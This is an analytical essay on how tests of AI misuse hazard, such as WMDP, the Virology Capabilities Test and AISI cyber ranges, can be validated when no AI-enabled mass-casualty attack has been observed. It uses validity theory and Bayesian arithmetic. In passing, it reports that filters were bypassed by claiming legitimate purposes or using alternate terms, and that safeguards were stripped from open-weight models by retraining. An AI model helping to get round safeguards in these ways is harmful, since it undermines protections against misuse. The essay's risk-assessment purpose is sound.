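# Validating AI hazard proxies without observed real-world attacks

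## What would it take to validate a test of AI hazard?

A hazard proxy is a measurable task or test whose result stands in for an AI model's contribution to real-world catastrophic misuse. It might be a virology exam, a simulated company network for a model to break into, or a laboratory trial with novices. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests on new models before release. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and what safeguards it needs.

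Validating a test means showing that its results support the conclusions people draw from them. The usual method is to record scores, wait, and check whether high scores preceded the event the test is meant to predict, called the criterion outcome. For a hazard proxy, that outcome is a catastrophic attack carried out with an AI model's help, and nobody has observed one with mass casualties. Researchers therefore have to validate these tests against something else, and how much evidence they need from that substitute depends on how far removed the test is from a real attack.

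### A quiz, a troubleshooting exam and a simulated network

The simplest hazard proxy is a written quiz. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of four-choice questions called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The current set has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget hazardous material. The question writers started from threat models, which describe who might attack, by what route, and which steps stand in the way. Because the questions are public, the writers left out the most dangerous knowledge and asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. WMDP therefore uses questions as a proxy for knowledge the writers would not publish, and treats that knowledge as a proxy for the ability to do harm.

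The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to laboratory work. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that made it, describes it as 322 text and image questions on practical virology, with a focus on working out why an experiment has failed. Many draw on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, above every specialist who had taken the test. Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative about real risk than WMDP, whose questions they compare to a science quiz. But it leaves out overtly hazardous material, and one developer writes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it measures relevant knowledge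 "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

In computer security, evaluators can build a copy of the target. AISI's versions, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks in which experts have arranged machines, services and weaknesses that an attacker must work through in order. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models,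 with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No biological test resembles its target this closely, because nobody can responsibly rehearse a whole biological attack.

### The chain from a score to harm

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) states that "[n]one of these evaluations directly measure biological risk". It is the founding document of a group that brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A test score is linked to harm through the model's capability, the help a user gets from it, and a completed attack, and each step needs its own inference.

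Inferring a model's capability from its test score requires assuming that the test drew out what the model can do and that the tasks resemble the real ones. A score describes one system under one procedure. NTI points out that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its result, and that evaluators do not always report the setting. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an older example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Test results therefore put only a lower bound on a model's capability.

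A capable model helps a user only if that person can obtain its assistance and benefit from it. This benefit is called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources available to them. A model may outscore every virologist and still provide no uplift to someone who cannot follow its answers or could have found them in a textbook. Safeguards also affect uplift, and may affect some users more than others. When three SecureBio specialists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, the models tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. SecureBio judged that this probably limits uplift for novices but may leave some for experienced people, who can do more with a high-level hint.

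Biology tests are weakest as evidence on the step from help to a completed attack. Before anyone infers a change in risk, NTI asks for a threat model that specifies the attacker, the setting and the route to harm, and for evidence that the measured capability weakens a bottleneck on that route or makes the harm worse. A bottleneck is a step at which most would-be attackers fail. If the bottleneck is access to materials, skilled hands or a working laboratory, a higher score on a knowledge test may be little evidence of greater risk. Ho and Berg found that the tests in use in 2025 barely measured manual skill or access to infrastructure. They also thought sceptics might overestimate these obstacles, since quite a few people already have access to laboratories.

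Finally, a completed attack has to cause large-scale harm, which depends on the weapon, the target and the response. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that its own measure of dangerous capability does not measure realised harm, which also depends on where a developer deploys the model, what the user intends and what filters sit between the user and the model.

A little arithmetic makes the distance plain. Let $N$ be the number of serious attempts in a year, $p$ the share that succeed, and $D$ the average harm from a success. Write 1 for a world in which a given model is available and 0 for the same world without it. The expected harm that the model adds is

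$$\Delta H = N_1 p_1 D_1 - N_0 p_0 D_0.$$

A test of the model alone gives information mostly about $p_1$, and only through the threat model. It gives no information about $N_0$, the number of people who would try anyway, or about how often they would succeed without AI.

The chain also explains why high and low scores should be interpreted differently. Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a high-scoring model is not necessarily unsafe. Ho and Berg interpret biology benchmarks the same way. But a low score is reassuring only if the first inference holds, because a badly run test also produces low scores. NTI therefore counts a poor result as evidence against a capability only when the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators made a proper effort to elicit it. When a score is high, the first inference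 is fairly safe, and the main doubt is about the later ones.

### Kinds of validity

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of validity from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity is therefore a property of the interpretation and use of the scores. For example, a driving test may be valid for granting licences but not for picking a racing team. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, takes the same view, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane.

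The driving test also illustrates the remaining terms. *Content validity* is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole subject, so a driving test that leaves out reversing has a gap. *Criterion validity* is agreement with an outside standard. It is called *concurrent validity* when the standard is available at once, such as the opinion of an instructor who has watched the candidate for months. When the standard arrives later, it is called *predictive validity*, the degree to which scores forecast an outcome such as crashes in the first years on the road.

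*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended quality. A driving examiner wants to measure driving skill, but the test might be measuring steady nerves or familiarity with the route. Scores should rise and fall with other measures of driving skill, such as simulator results (*convergent validity*), and should not track something unrelated, such as spelling (*discriminant validity*). Getting the same score on a repeat test does not show that the test measures driving skill. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can return a steady result while missing much of what it claims to measure.

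Specialists disagree about how these kinds of validity fit together. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats construct validity as the overall goal and the other kinds as evidence for it, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues treat them as separate and choose which ones matter based on the claim. They require stronger evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. Claiming that a model answers virology questions better than virologists requires very little evidence beyond the scores, while claiming that it would help a novice cause an epidemic requires evidence for every step of the chain.

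WMDP shows how modest the available evidence can be. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on the public and withheld questions, before and after a procedure that removes hazardous knowledge, and each time the models did about equally well on the two sets. This is convergent evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge, but it comes from only two models and compares two sets of multiple-choice questions from the same project.

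### A column of zeros

A licensing authority that wanted to know the predictive validity of its driving test would draw up a table with a row for each driver, a column for test scores and a column for later crashes. The equivalent for a hazard proxy has a row for each AI model. One column holds the scores, all from the same test under the same procedure. The other holds the later outcome, say the number of catastrophic attacks in which the model made the difference. With scores $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the ordinary correlation is

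$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. If every $y_i$ is zero, then so is their average, and so is every difference $y_i - \bar{y}$. The top of the fraction is zero and the bottom is zero, which leaves $r$ undefined.

If no attacks have been observed, the correlation between test scores and attacks is undefined, which is different from zero. A correlation of zero in a table with many attacks would count against the test, because it would mean that attacks were no more common with high-scoring models than with low-scoring ones. A column of zeros isn't evidence either way, because the best-fitting line through the points is flat whatever scores the test gives.

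A single attack would do little to validate a test. For a given set of models, the correlation between test scores and attacks would depend entirely on how far above or below average the model used in that attack had scored. Test scores can also affect which models are used in attacks. Ho and Berg describe how Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level. If developers protect their highest-scoring models best and the protections work, attackers will turn to lower-scoring models, and a good test could end up negatively correlated with attacks.

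*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) includes a worked example that rates a harmless stand-in task and its dangerous counterpart on 18 features, computes a similarity of 0.78, and converts this into a probability of 0.88 that the stand-in is valid. The conversion uses a logistic curve with two constants, 0.75 and 1.59. The paper assumes both for illustration and proposes that researchers later estimate them from pairs of tasks already tested against each other. The result depends heavily on these constants, which would give even a stand-in with no similarity to its counterpart a 0.68 probability of being valid. A proper estimate would still only relate one task to another, so researchers would also need to validate the link between the task and a real attack.

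### What can take the place of the missing outcome

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the available kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments rank lowest; they drew attention and money to the problem but rarely persuade sceptics. Evaluations of the model alone come next, and the essay describes their faults: answers leak into training data, tests become too easy within a few model generations, and developers have a reason to keep scores low once regulation depends on them. Uplift studies with human participants in real laboratories rank higher, and incidents and near-misses rank highest.

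Each level reaches further along the chain, and each costs more than the last, up to the uplift studies. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, but far less to rerun on a new model. A large enough uplift study costs millions, so researchers might manage one a year, while new models appear every few months. SecureBio hopes to use a few such studies to anchor many cheap tests, through benchmark results it calls "correlates of uplift".

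SecureBio makes benchmarks, so its case for them deserves some caution. Its *2025 in Review* notes that all the frontier laboratories have cited its tests, but calls it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. Researchers elsewhere are no more confident. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found recent gains concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", but nobody has yet shown that those tasks are relevant.

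SecureBio warns that even a real incident, the evidence at the top of the hierarchy, might not settle whether AI was decisive. It guesses that the first offenders would be people who could almost have managed without AI and got a little extra help. Investigators would have to establish what those people would have done without it, and the inquiries into the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo took years even without that question. Finding chatbot transcripts on a suspect's computer would therefore not be enough to record an attack as one that AI made possible.

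What remains is to look for a substitute criterion, something observable that researchers can use for validation in place of the missing outcome. There are four main candidates:

- Uplift trials compare people with and without AI on the same task, and so observe help for a user directly, though on a harmless task and with volunteers who have no wish to attack anyone.
- Past weapons programmes and attacks show where determined people failed before AI existed, and hence whether a test examines a step that ever stopped anybody.
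- Misuse telemetry, the records that AI providers and security agencies keep of attempted or actual malicious use, concerns real offenders, and in computer security it includes completed attacks.
- Expert judgement supplies probabilities for events that have not happened, as in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for which six specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave their own estimates of yearly deaths from epidemics that a lone attacker starts.

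## What does the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks show?

Nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty attack that an AI model made possible. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early-2026 piece of journalism, states that AI-enabled biological attacks "haven't happened yet". Official and scholarly sources are less blunt but consistent with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, documents criminals and state-backed groups using AI in real cyberattacks, but its chapter on biological and chemical weapons describes only tests, trials and safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) states that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity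 Issues* describes Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, but notes that they were working scientists and that the company did not claim they meant harm.

A sceptic can turn this record into an argument against the tests. Ho and Berg found that models now clearly beat human experts on most public biology benchmarks, whereas in early 2023 they mostly trailed them. Anyone with an internet connection can use such models, and their safeguards are imperfect. The cyberattacks show that malicious people are quick to adopt AI where it helps them. If high scores meant that a model could get an angry amateur most of the way to a weapon, somebody would have used one by now. Since nobody has, the sceptic concludes that the tests exaggerate how much models help.

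The absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks is evidence against a hypothesis that predicts them, and the more attacks the hypothesis predicted, the stronger that evidence is. Published sceptics tend to rely on other evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), for example, reviews the available studies and finds them too weak to support the popular concern.

### Two quiet years in Bayes' rule

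Bayes' rule gives the size of the loss. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the hazard proxy is right, so that high-scoring models really do raise the risk of an attack, and let $W$ be the hypothesis that it is wrong and they do not. Write $r$ and $w$ for the probability of an attack in any one year under each. After $t$ years without an attack,

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{quiet})}{P(W \mid \text{quiet})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \left(\frac{1-r}{1-w}\right)^{t}.$$

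The first fraction on the right is the odds someone gave the proxy beforehand. The bracket compares how probable each year without an attack was under the two hypotheses.

For $w$ and $r$, take 0.15% and 1.0%, which are GovAI's estimates of the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic, without and with certain AI capabilities. Two quiet years then multiply the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.990}{0.9985}\right)^{2} = 0.9915^{2} = 0.983.$$

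The odds fall by 1.7%. Somebody who began at 50% that the proxy was right should now be at 49.6%. To cut the odds tenfold, the world would have to stay quiet for

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln (0.9985/0.990)} = \frac{2.303}{0.00855} \approx 269 \text{ years}.$$

A year without an attack does little to distinguish the two hypotheses, because its probability is 99.85% under the first and 99% under the second, even though an attack is nearly seven times as likely under the second.

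The 1.0% is a guess, and GovAI's 90% range for it runs from 0.15% to 13%. At 0.15%, the two hypotheses predict the same thing, so an absence of attacks can't distinguish them however long it lasts. An absence of attacks starts to provide useful evidence within a working lifetime if the figure is 13%. The table keeps $w$ at 0.15% and varies $r$, with a 50% row for comparison.

| Yearly chance of an attack if the proxy is right | Chance of two quiet years | Odds on the proxy after two quiet years | Quiet years needed to cut the odds tenfold |
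|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 98% | multiplied by 0.98 | 269 |
| 13% | 76% | multiplied by 0.76 | 17 |
| 50% | 25% | multiplied by 0.25 | 3.3 |

Two years also slightly overstates the relevant period. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025, and before models reached roughly that level, even someone who trusted the tests had little reason to expect an attack.

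### The rule of three

If $n$ independent trials have produced no event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event's probability is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report operations without a single death. The limit is the probability $p$ at which $n$ trials without an event would be 5% likely. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$ because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3.

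*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Radiologists have given a new dye to 167 patients with no reactions. By the rule of three, its risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old dye.

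If each year counts as one trial, the bound on the probability of an AI-enabled attack is nearly useless. After two years without an attack, the $3/n$ shortcut gives an impossible upper limit of 150%; Eypasch and colleagues offer the shortcut only for $n$ above 30. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 78% a year after two years without an attack and 45% after five. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1% would take about 300 years without an attack.

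Counting users rather than time adds no evidence about the same period, though the sceptic might prefer it because there are so many users. Suppose a hundred million people had used capable models for two years without an attack. The upper limit would then be three attacks per hundred million users. That rate sounds tiny, but across all the users it allows three attacks in those two years.

An upper limit of 78% shows only how little the years without an attack rule out, so it shouldn't be read as a best estimate, which has to draw on other knowledge. For the new dye, Winkler and colleagues start from what doctors already knew about the old one. Given the same 167 patients, they are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, far under the rule of three's 1.8%. Most of the difference comes from the starting belief (the prior).

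An analyst also can't avoid this problem by choosing a prior that is supposed to contain no information. Statisticians have several such priors, and Winkler and colleagues show that they give very different estimates when no events have been observed. After two years without an attack, treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a 25% chance of an attack in the third year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 17%. Neither estimate is reasonable for something this rare. A forecaster who starts at 1%, as confidently as if that figure came from a century of observation, moves to 0.98%. The absence of attacks therefore gives people who disagreed about AI and biological weapons in early 2025 almost no reason to agree now.

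### What the silence does count against

The absence of attacks has made some views considerably less likely. The bottom row of the table shows the view, as of early 2025, that models like o3 brought an even chance of an attack every year. The odds on that view have dropped to a quarter of what they were, and another year or so without an attack would reduce them to a tenth of their original value.

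Few people state a rate, however, which makes their warnings hard to score. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries that powerful AI could give a large number of malicious people of average ability an easy way to kill millions, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". If "sooner" meant within a year of the first model to beat virologists on a troubleshooting test, the record would already count against the warning. But the record can never count against it as stated, because it includes no date and doesn't specify a model.

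The view that AI draws many amateurs into attempting attacks is easier to test, because it also predicts many failures. Suppose it predicts ten attempts a year, of which one on average becomes public. The probability that none becomes public in two years is then $e^{-2}$, about 14%. Arrests, accidents and botched releases should appear well before a successful attack, so a careful search that found none would be stronger evidence against this view than the absence of a mass-casualty attack is.

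### Silence when the tests are right

The arithmetic so far assumes that the risk begins as soon as a capable model exists, that an attack would be noticed, and that nothing is holding attackers back. Each assumption could be wrong, and the errors would not all support the same conclusion about the risk.

Few people want to carry out a biological attack. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, but biological attacks are extremely rare. The biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argue that people intent on harm choose the tool most likely to work. That is nearly always a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, since nobody can aim or time an epidemic. Two of the experts also estimated how many Americans have the means to misuse viral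 genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000, while Michael Montague, who applied stricter criteria for skill and unsupervised laboratory time, estimated 40 to 70.

GovAI guesses that about three in every ten million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus in a given year. Applying that rate to Sharkey's upper figure for the number of capable people gives roughly one attempt every 330 years. If AI made ten times as many people capable, and they were no more likely to try, there would be roughly one attempt every 33 years.

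If hardly anyone wants a biological weapon, that is a good reason to think the risk is low, but it also means the absence of attacks can't show that models are useless for making one. Tests of a model are evidence about what share of attempts would succeed, not about how many people try. If almost nobody tries, there will be no attacks however capable the model is, so their absence gives no information about whether the tests exaggerate the model's abilities.

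Attackers also need time to use a new capability. Montague's estimate assumes a project lasting several hundred days. Somebody who began one with o3's help in spring 2025 might have finished only recently, so an attack of this kind may have been possible for a year or less. If only one year counts instead of two, the even-chance view's odds fall by half, not by three quarters as in the table. An argument from delay needs to state how long the delay is, though, because a delay that grows by a year after every year without an attack is no longer a prediction.

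How much a count of zero shows depends on how thoroughly people have looked, which matters especially for failed and concealed attempts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking any report of zero events for how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example that zero burglaries reported by 99% of a city's people is much better evidence of a safe city than zero reported by 10%. A mass-casualty attack would be hard to miss, although investigators might at first mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one. An amateur who gives up partway leaves little trace. The zero for completed attacks is therefore fairly reliable, but a zero for attempts would mean much less unless providers and police had searched for them.

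There has been no recent mass-casualty biological attack in which AI's role could have gone unrecognised, so the difficulty of attributing attacks to AI matters less now than it would if one occurred. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. SecureBio warned that investigators would struggle to show that AI was decisive in an attack, and cyberattacks already present a similar difficulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a rise in recorded cyberattacks could come from AI or from better detection.

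### Did the safeguards work?

The remaining explanation is that the tests correctly identified the hazard and safeguards prevented the attacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards in 2025, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If these safeguards worked, the absence of attacks is unsurprising.

To a sceptic this looks like a trick. If an attack comes, the tests were right, and if none comes, the safeguards worked, so nothing could ever count against the tests. The objection is fair against anyone who reaches for the safeguards only after the fact. It doesn't show that the explanation is false, and Bayes' rule makes clear what is wrong with leaning on it. Give a third of the probability to each of these views:

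- the tests are wrong, and the yearly chance of an attack is 0.15%;
- the tests are right and safeguards hold the chance down to the same 0.15%;
- the tests are right, the safeguards fail, and the chance is 50%.

After two years without an attack, the probabilities are 44% that the tests are wrong, 44% that the safeguards worked, and 11% that capable models are available and nothing prevents an attack. The absence of attacks has made the third explanation less likely, but it hasn't changed the odds between the first two because it was equally likely under both. Someone who defends the tests by pointing to safeguards therefore needs other evidence that would be more likely under one explanation than the other.

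If safeguards are stopping people from carrying out attacks, providers should be catching some of those people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it blocked worrying use, whatever the users intended. Skilled testers should also find the safeguards hard to defeat, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers getting past filters by claiming a legitimate purpose or using alternative terms. If ordinary users can do the same, safeguards are a poor explanation for the absence of attacks.

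The clearest difference should appear with open-weight models, which developers cannot control after release. Chan and colleagues note that once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can no longer monitor users, screen outputs or withdraw access. Other researchers have removed the safeguards from open-weight models by training the models further. So if safeguards are preventing attacks, people seeking this help should move to open-weight models, and the risk should rise once those models match the capabilities of the ones that companies chose to protect. If they reach that level and no attacks follow, safeguards on the closed models could not explain the absence. How long the absence must last to be informative again depends on the predicted rate. It would take three or four years if the predicted chance of an attack is 50% each year, and centuries if it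 is 1%.

If sceptics who say the tests exaggerate the danger predict only more years without attacks, their claim is as hard to refute as the claim that safeguards worked. They should also predict that people given a high-scoring model with its safeguards switched off will do little better at realistic laboratory work than people without one. Researchers can test that prediction without waiting for an attack.

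## Can a test be validated by theory and by its relation to other tests?

Psychologists had to validate tests without an outcome to check them against long before AI evaluators did. No event in people's lives shows for certain how anxious or creative they are, so a test of anxiety can't be compared with later events the way a test for drivers can be compared with their later crashes. Cronbach and Meehl served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked on this problem from 1950 to 1954. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), they advised researchers to work out what a theory of the quality being tested predicts about test scores, and then check those predictions.

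### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl called the full set of predicted relations a nomological network. Its links may connect one observation to another, an unobservable quality to an observation, or two unobservable qualities to each other. Some of the links must involve something a researcher can observe, because otherwise no observation could contradict the theory.

They illustrated the idea with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies show that the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career plans. If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate with career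 plans, so the ambition interpretation becomes hard to defend. Neither the sweating nor the friends' ratings are a true standard of anxiety, so the case for the anxiety interpretation rests on the whole pattern of correlations.

A test can become better than the standard first used to validate it. People originally judged heat by touch, and they took mercury thermometers seriously because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physics explained why, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. This precedent is encouraging for hazard proxies but incomplete, because touch gave a rough measure of heat itself from the start, and evaluators have no such measure of AI-enabled attacks.

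Consider a virology exam that evaluators use to judge how well a model can help with practical laboratory work. A network for it might contain these predictions:

- A model's score should agree closely with its score on another test of practical laboratory knowledge.
- It should agree less closely with the model's scores in mathematics or law.
- Virologists should outscore other biologists, and a model stripped of its virology should do worse than before.
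- Novices should get further in a laboratory with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one.

None of these predictions requires an attack to test, and each could turn out false. If the last one failed, Cronbach and Meehl would see three possible explanations: the exam may not measure practical help, the theory that good troubleshooting advice gets novices further may be wrong, or the trial may have been a poor one, perhaps too short. They allowed researchers to change the theory but required new data to test the revised version. Without that rule, researchers could revise the theory to fit any result, much as "the safeguards worked" can explain any year without attacks. "Rationalization is not construct validation", they wrote. They thought that, until the evidence was in, a test should serve at best as a source of suggestions for other evidence to confirm.

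*The Validation Crisis in Psychology* (Schimmack) argues that few psychologists carry out this programme, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review that found a similar gap in AI research: only 53.4% of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity.

### From a score to a decision, one inference at a time

Samuel Messick broadened the idea of construct validity in 1989. He argued that every interpretation of a score depends on it, so it includes the other kinds of validity, and that the consequences of using the test matter too (recounted in Freiesleben, 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). Michael Kane turned this into a procedure, now known as argument-based validation. Anyone who wants to use a score writes down every inference between the answers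 and the decision, states what each one assumes, and tests the assumptions, starting with the doubtful ones.

Kane's usual inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For the virology exam they might look like this:

| Inference | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | The answer key is right | Specialists dispute the key |
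| Generalisation: from this score to all questions of the kind | The questions are a fair sample, and the model did not meet them in training | The score drops on newly written questions |
| Extrapolation: from answering questions to helping people | People can act on what the model tells them | Novices with the model do no better at the bench |
| Decision: from helping people to restricting the model | The model weakens a real bottleneck, and a restriction would restore it | Attackers could get the same help elsewhere |

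Each inference needs its own evidence. Better answer keys, for example, do not support extrapolation. A developer can also make only the earlier inferences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* interprets higher accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions only as greater recovery of the knowledge those questions cover, which is generalisation without extrapolation.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's networks to Kane's arguments, because an argument about the uses of a score can leave the quality being measured vague. Denny Borsboom, a rival theorist, is stricter than either side. He holds that a test is valid only if the quality exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show this for a language model's broader abilities. Evaluators of hazard proxies have little need to choose between networks and arguments. Under Kane's format, they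 must state the decision and the assumptions behind it, which a network might never include. But the extrapolation row needs a theory of why good answers help people, and Kane accepted that claims about theoretical qualities typically need a network.

### Do the questions cover the threat?

Generalisation depends on content validity, which researchers usually establish by defining a subject and sampling questions from it. This is fairly easy in medicine. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a depression questionnaire that a researcher compared with the nine official criteria for the illness. The questionnaire covered six, partly covered two and left out agitation. Hospital records can also show how common each condition is, and so how much weight it deserves in a test.

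There is no official list of the steps in an AI-enabled attack, so a test designer has to start from a threat model. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) does this more systematically than earlier benchmarks. Its framework, which begins with bacterial threats only, has five levels. It divides a threat into broad categories of activity, each category into elements, and each element into tasks. For every task, the designers list queries, meaning what an attacker might need to find out, and then write prompts, the exact words that an evaluator gives a model. They look for prompts that ordinary search tools could not answer. An evaluator can trace any prompt back to the activity it belongs to and add up the results for each part of the threat.

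The structure addresses a weakness of long, miscellaneous question lists. Ackerman and colleagues describe a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions on tacit knowledge, but whose correct answers together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. The average score makes that model look weak. An average can also overstate a model's improvement, because if twenty questions depend on the same skill, one improvement counts twenty times.

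They find two more gaps in earlier benchmarks. First, the benchmarks don't account for the different help that a state laboratory and a small extremist cell need. The cell is both more likely to attempt an attack and more likely to benefit from basic answers. Second, the benchmarks leave out the parts of an attack that aren't biology, such as keeping it secret.

Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who develops these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so designers have to rely on past cases and deduction, and attackers may think of routes that the designers missed. The framework can therefore show that a test covers its threat model, but not that the threat model is right.

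Ho and Berg's June 2025 review of eight developers is a rougher check on coverage, but it looks at the tests that companies actually ran. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight developers had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk. Even questions about laboratory work could test skills an attacker doesn't need. In one common set, the model has to find errors planted in published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

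Uplift trials did not fill the gap in manual skill either, because the ones that developers had reported were often conducted in text. Many tests came with too little detail for an outsider to judge their content. In one Anthropic trial, people using only the internet scored 25%. The threshold for concern was five times that baseline, or 125%, which is impossible to reach if the scale stops at 100%.

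Ho and Berg concluded that a serious biological risk was plausible and that existing tests could neither establish it nor rule it out. They did not conclude that the tests were useless. Virologists do not seem to rate manual skill far above other obstacles, and the tests covered a decent part of the route.

### Which questions still tell models apart?

A percentage score counts every question equally, including those that every model now gets right. Item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use for admissions tests such as the Graduate Record Examination, estimates each test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question. For a multiple-choice question $j$, the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers correctly is

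$$P_j(\theta) = c_j + \frac{1 - c_j}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}.$$

Here $c_j$ is the chance of guessing right, which is 0.25 with four options. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model's chance of answering correctly is halfway between $c_j$ and 1, and the discrimination $a_j$ controls how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

Suppose one model has an ability of 0 and another an ability of 2, and both answer two four-choice questions that each have a discrimination of 2. The easy question has a difficulty of −3, and both models answer it correctly more than 99% of the time, so it can't separate them. The hard question has a difficulty of 1, and the weaker model answers it correctly 34% of the time and the stronger one 91%. On a benchmark with ninety such easy questions and ten such hard ones, the models would have expected scores of about 93% and 99%, even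 though their success rates on the hard questions differ by 57 percentage points.

In a RAND study, Ellison and colleagues applied this method to dual-use biology benchmarks and used a taxonomy to interpret the results. They wanted to find out what AI can do now that it could not do before. Many tasks were no longer informative. The remaining tasks form a "discriminating frontier", which includes the difficult tasks behind the recent gains.

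Gains on hard questions may mean that models have begun to do work that used to require a specialist, which would matter more than gains on easy questions. But a question can also be hard because it is obscure, badly worded or attached to an unreadable image. The pattern of right and wrong answers is used to estimate difficulty, but it does not test the theory that harder questions indicate greater real-world risk. A task can also remain dangerous after it stops separating models, because if every model passes it, every attacker with access to a model may now have help with it.

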